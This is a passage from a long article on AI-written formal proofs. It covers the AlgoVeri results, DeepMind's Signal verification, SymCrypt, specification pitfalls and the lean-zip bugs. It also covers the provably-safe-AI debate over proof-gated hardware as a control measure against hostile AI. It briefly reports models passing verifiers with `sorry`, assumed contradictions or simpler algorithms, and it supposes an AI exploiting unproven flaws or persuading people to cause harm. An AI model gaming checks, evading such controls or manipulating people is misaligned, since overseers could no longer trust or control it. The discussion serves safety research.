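The three rates do not compare the languages well, because the tasks were different. Of the 6,368 Lean tasks that passed the quality checks, 4,006 came from a source with no counterpart in the other two languages. Many of these require several functions that work together, such as one that adds an item to a heap (a structure that keeps its smallest or largest item on top) and another that removes it. The researchers also inspected a sample of the translated specifications by hand and found a few that a trivial program could satisfy.

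### The same problems in three languages

*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by specifying 77 textbook algorithms with the same preconditions and postconditions in Dafny, Verus and Lean. These problems are harder than most earlier ones because correctness often depends on a whole data structure. A red-black tree, for instance, stores sorted data and has to stay roughly balanced. It is fairly easy to prove that one rearrangement keeps the data in order, but much harder to prove that inserting an item keeps the whole tree balanced.

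A program can meet the specification without using the algorithm the task required, so a language model also checked whether each accepted program used it. In the table, the first figure is the share of tasks for which the verifier accepted a program, and the second is the share for which the program also passed this check.

| Model | Attempts | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
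| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1, with 8 rounds of repair | 49% / 43% | 14% / 12% | 23% / 12% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 1, with 15 rounds | 56% / 40% | 26% / 25% | 9% / 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10, with 15 rounds each | 44% / 29% | 13% / 10% | 26% / 14% |

The first two rows contain the strongest commercial models in the test, and both scored far below the 82% on the earlier Dafny tasks. Zhao and colleagues think that many very simple tasks had inflated the earlier results. Gemini-3 Flash's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over the 15 rounds of repair. The open model GPT-OSS-120B soon stopped improving and gained more from starting again than from further repairs.

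The language model used as a judge rejected half of the Lean answers from GPT-5.3 Codex that had passed the verifier. Some rejected answers used `sorry` or assumed a contradiction, which a stricter checker would catch. Others met the specification but implemented a simpler algorithm, such as a version of union-find (a method for tracking which items belong to the same group) without the step that makes it fast. The judge can also be wrong, since its verdicts are not proofs.

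### Do automated solvers still have an advantage?

In Dafny, the solver Z3 handles the routine steps, so the model mainly has to find the right invariants. In Lean, the model has to write a proof that the kernel accepts, using the right tactics and lemmas. The models sometimes used tactics and lemmas that don't exist.

Automation can't be the whole explanation, because Verus also uses an SMT solver and its scores were about as low as Lean's. Models often struggled to write code that Verus could parse, and they also had to follow Rust's strict memory rules. GPT-OSS-120B did better in Lean than in Verus. Keeping the specifications the same may also have put Lean at a disadvantage, because Zhao and colleagues avoided the recursive definitions that suit it.

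By October 2026 the gap in success rates had closed, at least for the best tools. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports that the tool EasyProver resolved all 77 AlgoVeri tasks in Lean and all 189 tasks in Verina, an older Lean benchmark. When Verina came out in 2025, the best model its designers tested proved fewer than 5% of the tasks in a single attempt.

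"Resolved" can include showing that a task's claim is false, so it does not necessarily mean that the tool wrote a correct program. Zhao and colleagues cite the company Harmonic as finding errors in 10% of Verina's specifications, which would be about 19 tasks. A perfect score on Verina could therefore include some refutations and some proofs of specifications that are too weak. The 77 AlgoVeri results may not be comparable with the second figures in the table either, since those also depend on the judge.

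Dafny could still take less effort to use even if it no longer has a higher success rate. But according to *Signal Shot Pre-Launch* (2026), Lean now has its own solver-style automation, including a tactic called `grind`. It produces ordinary Lean proofs that the kernel checks, so users don't have to trust it as they have to trust Z3. Large programs remain a problem. Lean (2026) notes in a June presentation that the step of turning code and specifications into statements to prove has not yet scaled well in proof assistants.

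### Signal's compiled code

The Signal protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) that AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents, had verified part of libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation. The agents used the company's Gemini Carbon model. Google DeepMind also released the specifications, the proofs and a technical paper.

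The agents verified a compiled program instead of its source code. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes it as a small command-line program, or harness, linked with libsignal. It sets up a session between two people and exchanges messages. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* explains how the work proceeded:

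1. The agents described in Lean how AArch64, the instruction set of most phones, handles instructions, registers and memory, and how a Linux process behaves.
2. Researchers and agents wrote the specifications.
3. The agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the security of the protocol.
4. They wrote another 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled program follows the specifications, instruction by instruction.

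If the program behaves like the protocol's formal description, and that description is secure, then the program is secure too. Verifying the compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler. But compiling libsignal with a different compiler or settings can produce different instructions, and some of the 5.3 million lines would then need new proofs.

The main proofs cover the confidentiality and authenticity of messages, and two properties that matter when an attacker steals a device's keys. *Forward secrecy* means the stolen keys don't reveal earlier messages. *Post-compromise security* means the conversation becomes secure again once the attacker has lost access and the two devices have exchanged new keys.

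These proofs are *computational*, meaning that they put a limit on the chance that any attacker with realistic computing power succeeds. They assume that the underlying mathematical problems are hard and cover only attackers with ordinary computers. Against an attacker with a future quantum computer, the agents proved only that the initial exchange of keys stays secret, and that proof is *symbolic*. It assumes that nobody can break the encryption without the key, so it can't rule out attacks on the encryption itself. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that the protocol's way of confirming who is at the other end still relies on an assumption about ordinary computers.

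### The human share and the exclusions

About 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the security specifications and the processor description. Human experts reviewed every specification. The agents then audited the proof and flagged 1% of the codebase for a second look, according to the DeepMind text that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. If that means 1% of the Lean code, it is about 65,000 lines, which would take one person about 23 eight-hour days to check at ten seconds per line.

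This division of work was deliberate. In Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, Chaudhuri says he doesn't want AI systems to write both the goals and the proofs, because that would amount to setting their own exams. The specifications took most of the effort. Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers as saying "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

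To test the specifications, the team put two old bugs back into the code. Each time, the agents proved that the faulty version violated a security theorem. This shows that the specifications are strict enough to exclude those two bugs, but the team knew about both in advance. The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the current code.

Tom's Hardware calls the result a "complete formal proof" of the encryption code, which is too strong. The proof leaves out several things:

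- the rest of libsignal, beyond one-to-one sessions and messages
- the generation of keys, so the proof would still be valid if a faulty random number generator produced keys that an attacker could guess
- the low-level cryptographic routines, which the proof assumes behave as described
- the Signal and WhatsApp apps, which could leak a message before encrypting it

The harness also limits what the proof covers. *Pre-QED* (2026) gives the example of a harness that opens a file-like object, reads from it once and closes it. A proof about this harness can't rule out a bug that appears only when a program reads from the object after closing it. Likewise, the Signal proof covers only the ways its harness can call the library.

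DeepMind says the work took four weeks. According to Xataka, DeepMind did it for Signal free of charge and has not disclosed the cost. The four weeks are elapsed time, so a direct comparison with seL4's 20 person-years would require knowing how many people worked on the project and how much computing the agents used.

### Microsoft's SymCrypt

Microsoft Research describes how AI agents write and maintain Lean proofs about the Rust code in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure Linux. The verified parts include SHA-3, a standard method for computing a short fingerprint of a file, and ML-KEM, a key-agreement method that should withstand quantum computers. Windows and Azure Linux already use verified code.

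The proofs depend on a tool called Aeneas, which translates Rust programs into Lean functions. Programs that change memory in place are hard to reason about, because a change made through one variable can affect another. Rust's rules largely prevent this, so Aeneas can often translate such code into functions that return new values. For example, a Rust procedure that adds 1 to a number stored in memory becomes a Lean function that takes a number x and returns x + 1, or an error if the result is too large.

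The developers could keep their optimisations, including code written for particular processors. When they change the code, the agents update the proofs. Unlike the Signal proof, this one is about source code, so users also have to trust Aeneas and the Rust compiler.

SymCrypt falls between existing software and software designed for verification. The library was originally written in C, and in 2025 Microsoft announced that it was rewriting parts of it in Rust, partly so that it could verify them with Aeneas. Estimates of the effort needed to verify SymCrypt should therefore include some of the effort of rewriting it.

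### What a proof costs now

Proofs are still long compared with the code they cover. This table gives examples, regardless of whether people or AI systems wrote the proofs. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes an engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. The last two rows cover financial programs that already run on the Ethereum blockchain, from *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026).

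| Program | Designed for verification? | Code | Lines of proof | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| seL4 | Yes | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 23 per line |
| SafeJIT | Yes | 6,476 lines of C | 485,000 | 75 per line |
| WETH9 | No | 3,124 bytes | 15,221 | 5 per byte |
| Uniswap pair | No | 11,293 bytes | 95,581 | 8.5 per byte |

SafeJIT's ratio is high partly because it has separate proofs for two kinds of processor and both go down to machine code, whereas seL4's original proof stopped at C. An early version of SafeJIT needed 45 lines of proof per line of C, and the ratio rose as the developers added optimisations. They compile each code generator as a separate function, so changing one mostly requires rechecking only that function's proof. Owners of existing software may not be able to restructure it this way.

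Length is a poor measure of effort when an AI system writes the proof. At seL4's rate of about 10,000 lines per person-year, people would have needed 650 person-years to write 6.5 million lines. This figure probably exaggerates the labor saved, because the AI system's proof may be much longer than it needs to be.

According to Lean's June presentation, verifying the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs, took 27 working days with Claude. The borrow checker ensures that programs use references to data safely. The work was estimated to take five to six months without AI, so if that estimate was right, Claude made it about four or five times as fast. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) moved the CompCert compiler from Rocq to Lean in six weeks with coding agents. The original took about six person-years, but the agents had its finished proof to follow, including all the invariants.

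### What the choice of tasks may hide

Signal was an unusually good candidate for verification because it has a precise published specification and experts had been formally analysing parts of it for years. Bhargavan (2025), in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, describes how his company Cryspen worked with Signal on its newest key-changing method from the start of the design. Xataka reports that earlier verification gave DeepMind a head start. People had therefore designed part of this existing software with verification in mind.

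SymCrypt's algorithms are also easy to specify, because public standards define exactly what they should output. A web browser or a payroll system has no such standard, so somebody would have to write a specification before an agent could prove the program correct.

Most software also has more bugs than Signal's core. A program that violates its specification cannot be proved correct, so the agents would first have to find each bug, and the developers would have to decide whether to change the code or the specification. The four weeks spent on Signal included little of this work because the agents found nothing new to fix.

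Cryptographic libraries are the kind of software for which people most want proofs. That is a good reason to verify more of them, and perhaps other small, critical components, even if they are unrepresentative of software in general. But verifying them gives little indication of how much work it would take to verify a whole operating system or messaging app. Chaudhuri himself says in The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* that there is "a long distance to go" before the method works for all software.

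The evidence so far also comes mostly from successes. Benchmarks report how many tasks the models failed, but a company that spends a month failing to verify a program has little reason to publish that result. Textbook algorithms appear in many books and online repositories, so a model may have seen similar programs or proofs in training. A more informative test would choose existing programs at random, before anyone knew whether they were easy to verify, and report the failures and the amount of computing used along with the proofs.

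## Whether the specification captures what is wanted

A proof checker accepts a valid proof of the wrong specification as readily as a valid proof of the right one.

### A proved sorting program that doesn't sort

Suppose someone specifies a sorting program in Dafny by requiring only that the output be in order:

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
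{
  r := [];
}
```

The program always returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers out of order, so the postcondition holds for every input and the proof succeeds.

The obvious repairs leave gaps too. Take the input 2, 1, 2 and add one requirement at a time:

| Requirement added | A wrong output that still passes |
| --- | --- |
| The output is in order | the empty list |
| It is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
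| Every number in it comes from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| Every number in the input appears in it | 1, 1, 2 |
| Each number appears as often as in the input | none |

In Dafny the last requirement is `ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)`. Together with the first, it allows exactly one output for any list of numbers. For a list of customers sorted by surname, the two requirements can allow several outputs, because two Smiths can appear in either order. Someone who had already sorted the list by first name would want the Smiths to stay in that order, and would have to add that requirement to the specification.

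### How specifications go wrong

The order-only specification is *too weak*, meaning that it accepts programs nobody wants. One way to detect a weak specification is to break a correct program deliberately and see whether the specification rejects the broken versions. In 2024 Madeline Endres and colleagues used this test on postconditions that language models had written from plain-English descriptions. The models' postconditions also caught 64 real bugs in a collection of past faults in Java programs. Another method is to have a solver find one input and two different outputs that both meet the specification. For the sorting program, it might return the input 2, 1 with the outputs "1, 2" and "empty list", and a person would see the problem at once.

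A *vacuous* specification holds for reasons unrelated to the program. If the precondition requires a list in strictly increasing order that also contains a duplicate, every program meets the specification, because no such list exists. A verifier can detect this by trying to prove `false` from the precondition alone. In a subtler version found in hardware, "every request gets a reply" is true of a chip if a design error prevents all requests. A tool can detect this by replacing "gets a reply" with "false" and checking again. If the property still holds, no request ever occurs. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in 1997 that typically 20% of properties passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that every such pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the surroundings.

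A *mistranslated* specification is precise but expresses something other than what its author meant. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A formula copied symbol by symbol from a textbook can therefore become false, or become true for a trivial reason. Such errors are common. In 2025 Azim Ospanov and colleagues found discrepancies between the English and formal versions of more than half of the 488 problems in miniF2F, a widely used set of mathematics problems, although they also counted simplifications, which need not make a statement false. When the Verina benchmark appeared that year, the best language model wrote an accurate and complete specification on its first attempt for only about half of the tasks.

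Running a specification on examples with known answers catches many mistranslations. Trying to prove its negation catches others, since a specification that no program can meet is wrong. One can also have two people or models translate the same sentence separately and then try to prove the translations equivalent, though both translators may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

Finally, a specification can express what its author wanted but rest on a *false assumption*. A sorting program may assume that any two items can be compared. Floating-point numbers include a special value, "not a number", that is not less than, equal to or greater than any value, so a list that contains it may come out in the wrong order. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems with proofs of correctness and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code that connected the proved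 part to the network and operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Finding such bugs requires testing the assembled system, because the proofs do not check their own assumptions.

De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, suggests avoiding many of these failures by using an inefficient but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. A sorting program could try every ordering of the input until it finds one in which the numbers increase. For 20 numbers, that may take about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> attempts, but the program is easy to understand. The developer then proves that a fast program always gives the same output. This rules out a program that always returns the empty list, because the slow program gives a definite answer for every input. The method doesn't help if the slow program is wrong,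 and it doesn't check speed or memory use.

### Lean-zip

De Moura, Lean's chief architect, presented a compression library as a sign of what AI systems could now verify. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, had asked Claude to convert zlib, a widely used C library, into Lean. CC (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, counts about 660 sessions with Claude Code between February and April 2026. The main theorem about the result, lean-zip, covers all data d of less than a gigabyte and every compression level ℓ:

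$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d, \ell)) = d$$

According to de Moura, the size limit was a by-product of how Claude built the proof. In the version Lean presented in June, the caller chooses the limit.

On its own, this theorem is weak, because a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged also satisfy it. Nobody suspects that lean-zip does this, since it passed zlib's existing tests and has further proofs about the compression format. But the theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, not the other data an attacker would send.

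In April, Kiran Gopinathan had Claude look for bugs in the library by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude would give up early if it knew the code was verified. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how 16 fuzzers ran the code more than 105 million times in about 19 hours and exposed two bugs.

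One flaw allowed a denial of service, in which an attacker crashes the program. The header of a ZIP file gives the size of its compressed data. Lean-zip's archive parser requested that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and stop. The ordinary `unzip` program handles such a file without crashing. Lean-zip had no theorems about its archive parser. Nobody had written the specification "No read requests more bytes than the file has left", which would have been enough to expose the bug.

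The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which is part of the trusted base. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. Because 64-bit arithmetic wraps around at 2<sup>64</sup>, this sum came to 23 when n was 2<sup>64</sup> − 1. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but let the program read far more into them, which could overwrite other data in memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 until then.

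Neither bug contradicts the theorem, and some readers objected to the post's title for that reason. But someone who installs a ZIP library gets the parser and the runtime along with the proved part. The fuzzers found no memory errors in the code that Lean generated from lean-zip. This is weaker evidence for the proofs than it seems, because Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in unverified programs.

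### Why nobody can specify "recognises pedestrians"

The missing property of lean-zip's parser can be stated in one sentence, but nobody knows how to write a comparable specification for perception. One such property would be "if the image shows a pedestrian, the network answers 'pedestrian'". The network's input is a list of pixel values, so the precondition has to define which lists show a pedestrian.

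A person and a life-size photograph of that person on the side of a bus can produce the same image, so no condition on pixels is true exactly when a pedestrian is in front of the camera. A formula that instead captured "looks like a pedestrian to most people" would itself be an excellent pedestrian detector, and a developer could use it in place of the network. If the formula is a second network, a proof shows only that the two networks agree.

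Local robustness uses labelled examples instead of a formal definition of a category such as "pedestrian". Suppose a person has labelled an image correctly, and no change of at most ε alters whether it shows a pedestrian. If a network classifies that image correctly and is locally robust to changes of at most ε, it also classifies every image within ε correctly. The verifier proves the robustness, but it assumes that the label is correct and that such small changes don't alter it.

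The assumption that a small change leaves the correct answer the same is hard to doubt for changes of 2 steps out of 255, but it can be false for larger ones. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues altered pictures of handwritten digits by amounts that networks were proven to withstand, and people then read some of the pictures as different digits. The specification required the networks to keep their original answers, and the proofs guaranteed that they would, so they got these pictures wrong.

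Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry have proposed specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle instead of the network, for instance by requiring that the car never come within a certain distance of a person. Distances and speeds have exact definitions, but proving such a property requires a model of how the car moves, how people move and what the camera records.

### The case for provably safe AI

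Some researchers want to extend this approach from vehicles to the most powerful AI systems. The boldest version comes from Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. However intelligent a system is, it can't prove a false statement or do something provably impossible.
2. Proofs are cheap to check, and the checker doesn't need to trust whoever found them. One proof checker has only 300 lines of Python.
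3. People can therefore demand a proof of safety for any program or action that an AI system proposes, even if they don't trust the system.
4. AI will soon make it affordable to write such programs and proofs.
5. If computer chips, DNA synthesisers and drones refuse to operate without a valid proof, even a hostile AI system can't use them to do harm.

Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, because they think a hostile system would very likely find and exploit flaws in anything without a proof. People would write the specifications, with help from AI. Most of the programs that run would be ordinary code, because they consider neural networks too messy to verify. AI systems would write this code, or researchers would use AI to extract the algorithms that a network had learned and convert them into code.

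In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, described a more general framework with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The vehicle that had to stay within a metre of the centre of its lane is a small example. Its world model is the equation for its next position, and its safety specification is the one-metre limit.

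The guarantee can also be a probability. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, gives the example of limiting the chance of harm compared with doing nothing. For a world model W, this could take the form

$$\Pr\nolimits_W(\text{harm if the system acts}) \;\le\; \Pr\nolimits_W(\text{harm if it does nothing}) + \delta$$

Somebody has to choose δ and define "harm". If the system controls a power grid, a short blackout in a city and a long one in a village may both count, and people will disagree about which is worse. De Moura points out that a formal specification doesn't settle such disagreements, but it makes the choice public.

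### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects mainly to the world model. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that engineers have never had a proof about how a machine will behave in the physical world. He gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that its software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

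Biology is much harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesisers that operate only with a proof of safety. Dickson replies that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed for such a simulation would also be missing. Researchers at Google needed years to map a millionth of one human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proofs would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

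Omohundro answers that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems so that their safety is provable. He gives the same reply to the objection based on the halting problem, where it works well. For the physical world, he adds that physicists know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and rules for safe design.

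Nobody can calculate the behaviour of a drone or a cell from the laws of physics alone, so engineers use approximations that work under limited conditions, and they add safety margins. This is adequate for a bridge exposed to wind, but an attacker can deliberately look for conditions under which an approximation fails. For example, a proof that one process can't write to another's memory usually assumes that memory changes only when something writes to it. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that reading one row of a memory chip repeatedly in quick succession can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Designers of verified systems could allow for this effect only after it was discovered.

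Still, Dickson's virus example partly responds to a claim that the proposals don't need to make. One reader pointed to narrower goals set out by the proposals' supporters, such as a synthesiser that provably can't make particular pathogens, or AI hardware that works only in one place or for a limited time. These goals don't require simulating a body. For example, a synthesiser's software could compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, and engineers could prove that it rejects every match.

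The difficulty then arises again in the specification. "Rejects every sequence on this list" is provable but too weak, much like "the output is in order", because a list doesn't cover a pathogen that nobody has seen before, and a customer might order short, harmless-looking pieces and join them. "Rejects every harmful sequence" is what people want, but it has no formal definition, so Dickson's objection is convincing here. The same is true of software that can affect other systems. One can specify that a program keeps its own keys secret, but specifying that it never harms anyone else's computer would require a model of every computer it might contact, including bugs that nobody has found.

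Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that their machine is the one the proof describes. The machine might have a hidden circuit or a manufacturing defect, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware at all. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on secure hardware and cryptographic checks to address this problem. In 2026 Ammann still listed it among those that need further research.

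### The remaining premises

The premise that AI would make proofs practical was the most speculative in 2023, and it has held up best. In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI systems to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. Since then, AI agents have written the proofs about Signal's compiled code. De Moura also reports that one mathematician working with an AI agent took three weeks to formalise the Prime Number Theorem, which describes how common prime numbers are. The previous formalisation took dozens of people more than a year. Dickson had accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, but he saw little evidence that it would help as much with models and specifications. Evidence on that point is still limited, since people had to review every specification for Signal.

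The premise that no system can prove a falsehood is true of logic but not of the checkers people use, two of which accepted the Collatz disproof. This seems fixable with better checkers, but replacing neural networks with code that people can verify is harder. The most capable AI systems are still neural networks, and researchers have extracted verifiable explanations only from very small models and from parts of GPT-2. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he denies that this can replace research on the safety of AI systems themselves. He says that doing without generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

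The claim that proof is the "only path" doesn't follow from the other premises, because a system can be safe without anyone having proved it. A proof also protects only against what its specification excludes. An AI system that can't run unapproved code might still persuade a person to do something harmful, unless the specification covers persuasion, which nobody has formally defined.

### What the Safeguarded AI programme has shown

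The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple started it in 2024, and it runs until the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could control or advise on physical systems, such as power grids, with quantitative guarantees. Ammann writes that the programme was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals.

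The plan has changed a lot since then. ARIA cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems and moved its £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

The agency then cancelled the planned second phase of its projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that the programme had allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, and that events had proved this wrong. By May 2026 Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely. This weakens the fifth step of Tegmark and Omohundro's argument, which requires hardware makers worldwide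 to enforce the same rules.

ARIA's stated reason for leaving physical systems was the speed of AI progress, not a failure to model them, so the change doesn't prove Dickson right. But it means the programme hasn't yet tested his main objection. The project ARIA features most prominently concerns the supply of medicines. By June 2026 the team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and chosen promising applications, and was working with companies to build and test them. ARIA did not report a guarantee for any supply chain in operation.

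Better evidence supports Omohundro's advice to design systems for verification, at least where the threat is a cyberattack. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme, HACMS, in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real vehicles, one of them a helicopter. The proofs covered what the software would let an attacker do, not whether the helicopter would stay in the air. In late 2025 Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration of ARIA's tools was also security software, a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.
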